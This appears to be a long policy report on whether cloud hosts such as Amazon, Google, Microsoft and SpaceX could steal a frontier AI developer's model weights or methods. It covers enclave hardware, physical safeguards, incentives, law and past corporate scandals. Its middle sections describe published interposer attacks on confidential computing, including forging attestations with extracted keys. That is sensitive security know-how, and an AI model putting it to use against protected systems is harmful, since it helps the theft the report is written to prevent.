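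In the post accompanying the paper, Anthropic said it was building a version of this design. The loader would run in a separate virtual machine and accept only programs that several engineers had reviewed. A hacker who took over the rest of the server would still not get the weights. But this interim design relies on the host's hypervisor to isolate the loader, so it would do little against the host's hypervisor engineer.

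In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts fell short, partly because most of what it recommended was not standard practice. The paper only partly supports this reading. It is a design guide and doesn't assess the data centres that hold Claude. But it states that products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft "make some of the guarantees" it describes, which implies that they didn't make all of them. It is also favourable to Amazon in one respect. Amazon designed Nitro to give its own operators no access, put that promise in its service terms and had an outside firm, NCC Group, review it.

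The companion post is better evidence for Habryka's view than the paper he cited, because it acknowledges that Anthropic still relied on its hosts for the hypervisor. So he was probably right about the hosts in 2025. The hardware has changed a lot since then, and neither document can show what the hosts offer at the end of 2026.

### What the platforms offer

Nvidia's confidential computing, now in its third generation, first came with the Hopper chips, including the H100. Chrapek and colleagues found that the H100 left its memory and the links between chips unprotected, a serious gap for a frontier model spread over many chips. As of September 2025, they could find H100s with confidential computing only at Microsoft Azure and Google. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption on the links between chips in a server.

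Nvidia presented the third generation, Rubin, in January 2026. It was the first to protect an entire rack, with every connection encrypted, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. Each rack's 72 AI chips and 36 main processors form a single protected area. One rack can serve a very large model, but training one takes many racks.

Sources conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts model weights in the AI chip's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both Hopper and Blackwell leave the weights there unencrypted and control only who may read them, because encryption would slow every calculation too much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the weights on Blackwell as encrypted. The difference matters less because this memory sits in the same package as the processor and is much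 harder to tap than an ordinary memory module in a slot.

Nvidia now also markets a product for the problem Anthropic faces. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes "Confidential Bare Metal", in which an AI developer operates and verifies dedicated machines itself and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This would remove the host's hypervisor, the weakest part of Anthropic's 2025 design. However, the description comes from the seller, and the machines would still be in the host's building.

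Less is public about the clouds' own AI chips. Amazon announced in April 2024 that it planned to extend Nitro's encrypted path to Trainium2. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs inside enclaves to keep users' data private. Neither announcement shows how the company protects Claude on rented chips. Anthropic could settle that by publishing, for each kind of chip it uses, whether the weights run in an enclave and who holds the keys.

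Some AI companies also send their weights to a customer's own building, where they have to keep out the machine's owner, just as Anthropic does when it rents SpaceX's Colossus 1. Nvidia lists SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division behind Grok, as using confidential computing with Dell to protect model weights on customers' premises. So at least one of Anthropic's hosts considers the technology good enough for some of its own weights. This endorsement is modest, because a typical business customer has far less skill and motive to steal a model than a rival developer does.

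### What it costs to run

Measurements suggest that confidential computing no longer slows models enough to give developers a good reason to avoid it, at least when the models are answering customers. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that an H100 produced 4% to 8% fewer tokens with the protection on, and that the loss shrank as the chip handled more requests at once.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, ran the same models on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, changing only the protection. The protection reduced performance by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but the loss could reach 30% to 40% with standard software.

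Most of that gap comes from how the main processor sends instructions to the AI chip. Encryption added about 12 microseconds to each instruction. A small test program imitated one step of producing an answer, using about 181 instructions. The protected step took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one when the processor sent the instructions one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded them beforehand and sent them as a single batch.

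Training lost more performance, 10% to 13%, because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data and have to encrypt all of it. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, so the loss could be higher for a frontier training run, which uses thousands of them.

Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, in line with the better results. A 3% loss on all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 would have come to about $270 million. That is a large sum but small next to the value of the model, and a developer worried about theft could reasonably pay it. Rewriting software for several kinds of chip and giving up the debugging tools that the protection disables may be a bigger obstacle than the lost speed.

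### The 2025 attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on these protections. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the server's main board and can observe or alter what passes between them.

| Attack | Type of server memory | What the researchers broke | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 (older) | Memory protection on Intel and AMD servers | About $50 |
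| WireTap | DDR4 (older) | Intel's SGX enclaves, including their attestation | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (current) | Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and, through them, attestation for Nvidia's AI chips | Under $1,000 |

The attacks work because the processors, to keep large memories fast, encrypt the same value at the same memory location the same way each time. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic for long enough can work out which encrypted values correspond to which original values. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), compares the result to a dictionary that translates encrypted text into plain text.

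TEE.fail did the most damage to the case for confidential computing because it exposed the secret keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a later review, reports that the researchers produced an attestation with nonsensical fingerprints that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. They did not have to break the chips themselves, because Nvidia's protection relies on the main processor's attestation of the server.

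The equipment for TEE.fail costs no more than the budget RAND assigns to a hobbyist hacker, but access is much harder to get. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attacker has to open the server and also control its operating system. That rules out nearly everyone on the internet. A lone technician or software engineer usually has only one of these kinds of access, but two colluding employees could have both, and the provider's leadership certainly does.

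KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, said that data centre maintenance staff and government surveillance were possible ways to gain access to the machine. It warned that the attack could leave no trace, and that the weakness would not be easy to fix because it is in the hardware's design.

The chip makers did not dispute the findings. Intel said the new research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" for the same reason. SecurityWeek reported that both companies had given much the same answer to the earlier attacks.

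Excluding physical attacks is sensible for most customers. A bank that uses a large cloud mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, and doesn't expect the cloud company to wire a spying device into its servers. It is also very hard to stop a well-equipped attacker who has physical access to the machine. But a frontier developer that hosts with a competitor wants protection from the company that owns the building, and the makers exclude the attacks that company is best placed to carry out.

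Because of the exclusion, the Intel and AMD processors in these studies also cannot by themselves meet one of RAND's conditions for using confidential computing at its higher security levels, SL4 and SL5. That condition, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, is protection against physical attacks.

Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* relays researchers' advice that such networks should require further permission before trusting a new machine. A frontier developer already follows this advice, since it chooses its hosts by contract. But if it relies on the host's good character to make the hardware safe, it is trusting the host again, and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

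Despite these attacks, an enclave is still useful because it blocks the easiest route to the weights, which is for someone who controls the hypervisor to read the memory remotely. A thief now has to touch the machine, and physical security can make that difficult.

### Guards, cameras and locked halls

A developer can use several physical safeguards that involve no encryption. The simplest is tamper evidence. A seal shows that somebody has opened a case, and a sensor can cut the power or erase the keys when the cover moves. These measures address interposers, because fitting one requires opening the server. Repairs also require opening it, so somebody has to check that each repair is legitimate and put on new seals. If the host does this, its leadership can order a fake repair as cover for tampering.

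Cameras and access logs have the same weakness if the host runs them. The developer gains much more if it installs its own cameras and the footage goes straight to its staff, without the host being able to edit it. Cameras alone don't resolve Habryka's doubt about where the weights are, because someone could copy the model to a server in another room while the footage showed an undisturbed hall.

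Attestation can help with this. A chip's signature identifies the chip but normally not the building it is in. The developer could record the identity of every chip as technicians install it in the hall, and set its own key server to refuse all other chips. A copy sent to another room would not receive a key. TEE.fail weakens this check, because a thief who extracts the signing key from a registered machine could impersonate it. But the thief would first have to open a machine in the hall, in front of the cameras.

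Under joint control of entry, nobody can open the hall without one person from each company, for instance because the door has two locks. This form of two-party approval is stronger than the usual one because the two people have different employers, so the host's executives can't order both of them to let someone in.

A dedicated hall contains only one customer's machines, so the host needs fewer people inside and can't use repairs to someone else's server as an excuse to send in a technician. The developer can also film and lock the hall, which it couldn't reasonably do in a room shared with a hundred other customers.

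The most drastic option is for the developer to own the site, which removes the host as a threat. But the developer's own guards, technicians and contractors then get the physical access that the host's staff had, and a young company may be worse at vetting and supervising them than Google is.

The table shows what each measure is likely to add. These judgements are based on how the measures work, because nobody has published tests of them at a site that hosts frontier models.

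| Safeguard | One rogue employee | A few colluding staff | The provider as an organisation | A state working through the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and tamper sensors | A lot | A lot, unless one of them can reset the alarm | Little if the host maintains them, more if the developer does | Depends on whom the state controls |
| Cameras and logs run by the developer | A lot | A lot, because an outsider reviews them | Some: they raise the chance of exposure | Some: a gag order on the host would not stop the pictures |
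| Joint control of entry | A lot | A lot | A good deal: the theft needs force, deceit or someone from the developer | Some: the state may be able to compel or recruit both guards |
| Dedicated hall | Some | Some | Little by itself | Little by itself |
| Site owned by the developer | Removes the host's staff but adds the developer's own | Same | Removes this thief | The state has to go through the developer or its suppliers |

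These measures work best together with an enclave. Without one, the host can read the weights through the management software without physical access to the machine. An enclave also needs physical security, because otherwise the host has plenty of time to attack it with cheap equipment. With both protections in place, the host's leadership would have to get past the developer's people at the site or find a flaw it could exploit remotely. Neither is impossible, but both would be riskier for the company than having a few of its own engineers quietly carry out an order.

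Joint guards and private halls also cost money and slow repairs, and the developer would need them everywhere its weights run. That is much easier at a few large sites than across dozens of ordinary cloud regions. A developer could keep its newest model at the protected sites and use the ordinary regions to serve older models, whose theft would matter less.

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for "datacenter physical security and platform security" to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It explained that these areas matter more as it builds its own data centres and runs more of its work on bare machines. The new goals are part of a wider programme of security improvements, "a strong majority" of which Anthropic aims to achieve by July 2027.

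The same update described a prototype of how the company's main work would run under extreme security, including networks with no outside connection. Anthropic used the prototype mostly to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose. Anthropic put less effort into physical controls because it prioritized other work. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to run some of its inference systems in isolated environments soon, and it had begun using the controls it had identified.

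A second prototype checks that Claude's answers come from a particular set of weights. This would reveal whether a host, or anyone else, had swapped or altered the model, but not whether a host had copied the weights and left the original running.

The Roadmap's public summary attributes the new goals to the growth of Anthropic's own data centres and bare-metal machines, and does not mention theft by a host. Improvements to bare-metal security should also help on rented machines. Anthropic's own sites will not replace those machines soon, because its contracts with Google and Amazon run into the 2030s.

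## What a provider would gain by theft and what it would lose

Anthropic will be renting machines from its competitors for years, so its security depends partly on whether anyone at those companies wants to steal from it. A technician, a group of colleagues, a company's executives and a government would each gain and lose different things by theft.

### Employees, groups and governments

A rogue employee who wants to publish the weights only needs a place to upload them, but one who wants to sell them has to find a buyer with enough chips to run the model. *18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*, the main American criminal law on the subject, makes knowingly buying a stolen secret the same crime as stealing it. The most likely buyers are rival developers and foreign governments, and a technician has no safe way to approach either.

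Stolen secrets can also help the thief's career. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who left with hundreds of confidential files, promoted his own start-up by citing his knowledge of Google's systems. A technician would struggle to build a company on a copy of Claude, but an engineer who had learned a customer's training methods could take them to a better-paid job.

Colluders have to share the proceeds and trust each other to keep quiet. They also need a common motive, which people who work different shifts in different departments may not have. That motive could be ambition. For example, if the team building a provider's own model is falling behind, its manager might ask a friend in the cloud division to show him how a customer builds its models. The company would benefit from that theft even though no executive had ordered it.

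A foreign state that can't buy enough advanced chips has a strong motive to steal, because better methods would let it do more with the chips it has. It has no cloud customers to lose and doesn't have to fear its own courts. It risks sanctions, a diplomatic dispute and the loss of an agent, but many states routinely take those risks for other secrets. The provider's own government has less reason to steal, since it can buy access, as American agencies do with Claude Gov. It might still want a copy free of the developer's restrictions.

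### What a rival company would gain

If a provider, acting as an organisation, stole Claude, it couldn't sell the copy openly, because Anthropic's researchers would probably notice a new Amazon or Google model that answered just like Claude. The provider would have to use the copy in private, and its engineers can already pay to use Claude. A stolen copy would add unlimited use without safeguards or a record at Anthropic. The provider could also retrain it or use it to train a model of its own.

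These advantages don't last long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The article also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average. A thief could therefore probably download a comparable model for free within a few months.

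Methods keep their value longer. By the central estimate described earlier, a six-month lead in methods reduces the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.4. A provider that planned to spend $7 billion on training with those methods would need about $17 billion to get the same result without them, so the whole lead would be worth roughly $10 billion to it. A real theft would be worth less, because the provider could learn some of the methods lawfully.

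### Cheaper ways to catch up

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). The developers allegedly focused on reasoning, coding and tool use. An American cloud company that did the same would break Anthropic's terms, but it would be much less likely to face criminal charges than if it broke into a server. Trade secret law expressly permits reverse engineering, though how far that covers distillation through fake accounts is unsettled.

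A company can also read published research for free and hire the people who know the methods. California, where most of the leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay a reported $650 million to license the models of the start-up Inflection, and hired most of its staff. New employees can't lawfully bring their old employer's documents or secrets, but they bring experience and a sense of which problems are worth working on.

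A cloud provider can hurt a rival without breaking into its systems or learning anything from it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power, which could raise competition questions.

The most direct substitute for theft is a licence, which Microsoft has for OpenAI's models. Under terms published in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2025). Its rights to "research IP", the confidential methods used to develop the models, would end in 2030, or sooner if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies define AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Research IP did not include the weights, the architecture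 or the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft's rights to those would last longer.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their deal in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says its licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The new deal drops the provisions about AGI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that it was winding down the transfer of frontier research methods, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the models. A person familiar with Microsoft's position described the result as "royalty-free access to a frontier model".

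Microsoft therefore has almost no reason to steal OpenAI's weights, and less reason than it would otherwise have to steal Claude's. It has more reason to steal OpenAI's methods, because it is losing access to them just as it becomes a competitor. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that Microsoft presented seven models of its own in 2026, including a reasoning model that it says it trained without help from OpenAI's models or anyone else's. A model trained this way appeals to business customers with strict compliance rules, so evidence that Microsoft had stolen methods would be particularly damaging.

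### What it would lose

A provider that stole a customer's model would first put at risk that customer's business, which it could otherwise count on for years. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, as of 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Many of the contracts bind Anthropic even if it doesn't use the machines. But a customer can usually end a contract after a serious breach, and stealing the customer's main product would surely be one.

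Amazon and Google would also reduce the value of their own stakes in Anthropic if a theft destroyed its lead. TechCentral.ie reported that investors were expecting a valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which each percentage point of ownership would be worth $15 billion.

A provider caught stealing a model could lose other customers. Banks, hospitals and governments keep confidential data on the same clouds, and a host that accessed one customer's machines could access theirs. Rival AI developers would have the strongest reason to leave.

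The threat of losing customers is limited because leaving a cloud is slow and expensive. Anthropic is so short of computing power that it might have to stay with a host it no longer trusted until it found replacements. Microsoft's cloud business kept growing after hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read government email in 2023. Customers would probably judge deliberate theft more harshly than Microsoft's carelessness, but the case suggests that not all customers leave after a scandal.

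### Contracts and the law

Cloud contracts forbid this kind of theft. Amazon's standard customer agreement bars Amazon from accessing or using customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law. Google's cloud terms prohibit training AI models on customers' data without permission, and Microsoft's allow it to use that data only for providing the service and related business operations. Standard terms usually cap a provider's liability to its customer, often at about a year's fees, although courts may refuse to apply a cap to deliberate wrongdoing. The largest developers negotiate their own contracts and keep most of the wording private.

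Four federal laws matter most. The first two in the table are parts of the Economic Espionage Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* summarises.

| Law | What it covers | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Theft for someone's economic benefit | 10 years in prison; $250,000 or twice the gain or loss | $5 million, twice the gain or loss, or three times the secret's value |
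| Economic espionage | Theft meant to benefit a foreign government | 15 years in prison; $5 million or twice the gain or loss | $10 million or three times the secret's value, with twice the gain or loss as an alternative |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting information through unauthorised access, for financial gain | 5 years in prison for a first offence, 10 for a repeat | $500,000 or twice the gain or loss |
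| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Civil lawsuits by the owner | Up to three times the damages, plus legal fees | The same |

If the table gives more than one figure for a fine, the largest applies. The value of a stolen secret includes the research costs that the thief avoided, so a host that saved $10 billion could in theory face a fine of $30 billion.

Trade secret law fits theft by a provider better than computer crime law does. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access without authorisation, but the host owns the computer, and its executives could argue that they had authorised their own staff. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. A prosecutor could reply that the customer's rented virtual machine was off limits to the host. No court has settled this for stolen model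 weights. Trade secret law avoids the problem because it protects the information, whoever owns the machine that holds it, but the developer must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.

### How the law worked in two cases

Ding's case shows that real sentences can fall far below the maximum. He worked on Google's AI infrastructure and began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files covered Google's chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into a supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While still at Google, he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he had an intern scan his badge at Google's office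 to make it look as if he was at work.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Each theft count carried up to ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts because the evidence didn't show that, when Ding took the files, he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year. That was still above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

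The government is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and in October it sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One of those four, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

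Ding's sentence is not unusually light. A former engineer at the chip maker Broadcom got eight months for taking secrets to a Chinese start-up, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Another engineer got 46 months for stealing secrets about missile detection. The prospect of a year in prison may not do much to deter a provider's technician who could make several million dollars, though the technician would also lose a career.

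*Waymo v. Uber* shows what can happen to a company that benefits from theft. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files shortly before he left in 2016. He founded a start-up that Uber soon bought. Google's car business, by then called Waymo, found out partly by luck, when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email that showed an Uber circuit board. Waymo sued Uber in 2017 and sought about $1.9 billion.

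Waymo and Uber settled during the trial in 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million, roughly an eighth of what Waymo had sought, and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its products. Uber said it had not used Waymo's secrets. It had fired Levandowski, who later pleaded guilty to one count of theft and received an 18-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

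Neither case involved a host that took a customer's secrets on its executives' orders, and a court might punish such a theft far more severely. But the maximum penalties are a poor guide to what a company should expect to pay.

### When theft would pay

A company that cared only about money would steal if

*s* × *G* > *d* × *L* + *C*,

where *s* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *d* the chance that somebody detects the theft and traces it to the company, *L* the loss that would follow and *C* the cost of trying. The break-even detection rate is

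*d* = (*sG* − *C*) / *L*.

If the true chance of detection is higher than this, the theft loses money on average.

An imaginary cloud company has a $110 billion hosting contract, the size of Anthropic's with Amazon. At a profit margin of 25%, losing the contract costs it $27.5 billion. Its other cloud profits are $50 billion a year, and losing a tenth of them for five years costs $25 billion. The company also owns 10% of the developer, which is valued at $1.5 trillion, so if the scandal lowers that valuation by 5%, the company loses $7.5 billion. The total is $60 billion before any fine. Suppose the theft costs $500 million to carry out and hide, and has an 80% chance of success, which is a guess about a provider whose leadership is behind it.

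| Gain from the theft | Break-even detection rate, no fine | Break-even detection rate, fine of three times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| $100 billion | Pays even if detection is certain | 22% |

The $2 billion row describes a provider that can get four fifths of a $10 billion advantage through hiring, published work and distillation. Theft would be worthwhile for that provider only if it were more than 98% sure of never getting caught.

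That is hard to achieve when several people know the secret. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, through conscience, a quarrel or a careless remark. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one exposes it within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This is more than double the break-even rate for a $10 billion gain with the full fine, and the cumulative risk grows every year. A handful of people might keep the secret for a year or so. Using stolen methods is likely to involve more people than copying them, because the researchers who train the next model may ask where the new ideas came from.

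On these figures, a large and healthy cloud company should expect to lose more than it gains by theft. But this does not hold in several situations. A rogue employee keeps the proceeds while the employer and the victim bear most of the damage, so the employee's own *L* is a prison term and a lost career. An executive whose job depends on catching up with competitors this year may also take a risk that would be foolish for the shareholders.

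A company close to ruin has less to lose, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If it will probably fail anyway, a theft that offers a small chance of rescue may look attractive even when the expected result is terrible. States don't depend on cloud profits or pay American fines, so most of *L* doesn't apply to them.

Very large gains are the most worrying exception. An executive might believe that the first company to automate AI research would take a permanent lead. A gain of that size could outweigh any ordinary loss, as the last row of the table shows. A fine that grows with the gain deters the executive only if they expect a court to impose it before the lead becomes irreversible. Better models may therefore strengthen the motive for theft even if the hosting arrangements stay the same.

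### SpaceX as a host

SpaceX is a better test of this reasoning than the older clouds because it builds Grok, a direct rival to Claude, and Anthropic is its largest customer. In May 2026 the companies agreed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). They have since expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is ready in December, according to its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

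The two companies' machines are also closer together than they first seemed. Willison (2026) noted in an update to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Anthropic had booked capacity in Colossus 2, where SpaceX trains Grok, as well as in Colossus 1.

SpaceX has a clear reason to want better methods, because Grok has attracted much less business than its leading rivals. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* quotes an analyst who said that Grok never gained enough users to fill Colossus 1. The article also reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal. By May he had met its senior staff and said he was impressed.

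SpaceX also has an unusual amount to lose. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Total revenue was $14.58 billion, so that customer paid about $5 billion, roughly two thirds of the AI division's revenue. SpaceX earns its AI revenue mainly by renting out data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Google also rents from SpaceX, for a reported $920 million a month, and would be unlikely to ignore a theft from another tenant.

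Anthropic can give 90 days' notice on one contract from January 2027 and on the other from March, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026). A short notice period lets a customer punish a host quickly, but it also means the host has less to lose, because the customer may leave anyway. At $3.1 billion a month, the 30 months from December 2026 to May 2029 would bring in $93 billion. With the same 25% margin, SpaceX would lose about $23 billion in profit if it forfeited all of that revenue, and a theft worth $10 billion would break even at a detection rate of about 32%, counting only this contract.

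If Anthropic has already given notice on both contracts, SpaceX has 90 days of payments left, worth about $2.3 billion in profit. If that were all SpaceX could lose, the theft would be profitable even if detection were certain. The risk of fines and of losing Google's business would still discourage it. But the temptation grows as a contract nears its end, so a developer should be most careful with a host it is about to leave, and should remove or destroy its keys before the relationship deteriorates.

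Musk also has a lawful way to hurt Anthropic. He wrote that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and Willison said that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Losing several hundred thousand chips at short notice could damage Anthropic more than the theft of a model it was about to replace. There is no public evidence that SpaceX has tried to read Claude's weights or learn Anthropic's methods.

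### Whether companies do this sort of thing

Like Karnofsky, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak doubted that a big cloud company would steal from a partner. He told Habryka on Twitter that a theft would be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the chance of Microsoft having a team that attacked its own American customers was about zero. Past scandals support part of this view.

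The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that since 2015 Amazon had run a company called Big River Services International, which sold goods on rivals' marketplaces to learn about their prices, fees and logistics. Its staff hid their connection to Amazon from those rivals and used non-Amazon email addresses. Amazon replied that companies commonly study their competitors. Big River gathered information that a real seller could have seen, so the case is evidence that Amazon would deceive rivals, but not that it would break into their systems.

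Amazon's treatment of its sellers is a closer parallel. In 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers on its marketplace to develop competing products, although company policy forbade it and Amazon had told Congress that it didn't do so. Amazon opened an investigation, and in 2022 it gave the European Commission a binding promise not to use sellers' private data for its retail business. Here a host used its customers' confidential information to compete with them, apparently through staff who wanted results. Encrypted model weights are much harder to obtain than a sales report, but the details a cloud engineer knows about a customer's training run may not be much harder to obtain.

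In 2012, while looking for the source of leaked Windows code, Microsoft searched a blogger's Hotmail account with its lawyers' approval but without a court order. When the search became public in 2014, Microsoft first argued that its terms of service allowed it, then promised to refer such cases to the police in future. Microsoft was trying to catch someone who had stolen its own property, which is a far better excuse than a provider would have for copying a rival's. But the case is still evidence against assuming that a provider's leaders would never open a customer's files.

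In a 1982 sting operation, the FBI caught employees of Hitachi, the Japanese electronics company, paying for confidential IBM documents. Hitachi pleaded guilty the next year and paid a $10,000 fine, then reportedly settled with IBM for about $300 million. Hitachi didn't host IBM's data, and it was buying what it thought others had stolen, but it was a respectable company that sought a rival's secrets despite having a great deal to lose.

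Habryka compared theft by a provider to Volkswagen's emissions fraud. From about 2009, Volkswagen sold around 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The fraud came out in 2015 and cost the company more than €30 billion. Habryka argued that Volkswagen cheated even though it had less to gain than a technology company would have from a leading AI model.

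The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows that large companies sometimes commit serious crimes despite disastrous risks, but it is a weaker guide to whether a cloud company would steal a model. Volkswagen's engineers were hiding a fault in their own product from regulators, and had no cheap, lawful way to make the cars pass emissions tests. A cloud company would be attacking a partner that has its own security team, and it could instead hire researchers, license models or distil them. Together, the precedents suggest that a theft planned by top executives is unlikely but possible, and that quiet misuse of customer information by ambitious staff is considerably more likely.

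### Habryka's estimates, a year later

In November 2025 Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of this kind of theft. He gave about a 6% chance that any of them would, within the next year, consider it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights this way. The second estimate covers a decision to target any competitor, not only Anthropic, whether or not the attempt would succeed.

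Habryka gave Hodak an example. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing Anthropic's weights would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it. The theft would then be worth 3% of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught were 10%, the theft would be worthwhile as long as getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. Habryka conceded that theft did not look like a good bet at the time, but thought it could become one within months.

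His example probably overstates the gain. Microsoft already had OpenAI's models, and a stolen copy of Claude would have gone out of date before it could raise the share price much. Amazon and Google would have been stealing from a company they partly owned. Six per cent looks somewhat high for these three firms in that year, though nobody has the data to settle it. Karnofsky limited his doubt to the period before AI became far more capable, and models have improved a great deal since.

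The year ended in November 2026 without a prosecution, a lawsuit or a credible public report accusing any of the three of such an attempt. This should lower the estimate, but only slightly. Suppose the chance of an attempt was 6%, and that the public would have heard of one within the year with a probability of 20%. After a year of silence the chance that one took place is

(0.06 × 0.8) / (0.06 × 0.8 + 0.94) ≈ 4.9%.

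Even if half of all attempts became public that fast, the figure would fall only to about 3%. The true rate of discovery may well be lower. Microsoft's search of the Hotmail account stayed out of the news for about a year and a half, Volkswagen's fraud for about six years and Amazon's Big River for nine. Ding copied files for a year before anyone stopped him. According to the indictment, Google learned he was running a rival company only after he had pitched it to investors in Beijing. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep quiet, preferring a private settlement to telling its customers that it had lost control of its weights.

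## How other standards and laws treat providers

Anthropic's ASL-3 text leaves open whether a host's engineer is an insider. Other standards, company policies and laws treat the same engineer differently, and few of their drafters seem to have considered a host that competes with its customer. It is useful to ask whether each one covers a provider's individual staff, covers the provider acting as an organisation, and protects methods as well as weights, and what evidence it requires from the developer.

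### RAND's rules for rented machines

RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model until SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL3, it tells the developer to let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits output, at most 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. These limits are consistent with RAND's usual use of "insider" to mean the developer's own employees. If a host's engineers counted too, Habryka's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 people would far exceed all three limits.

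RAND covers a host's staff under supply chain security instead of insider threats. At SL3, the developer must check any supplier "whose employees, code, or services could access sensitive organization materials" and confirm that its security matches the developer's own. A host's technicians are therefore probably not insiders in RAND's sense, but a developer claiming SL3 must still protect the weights from them.

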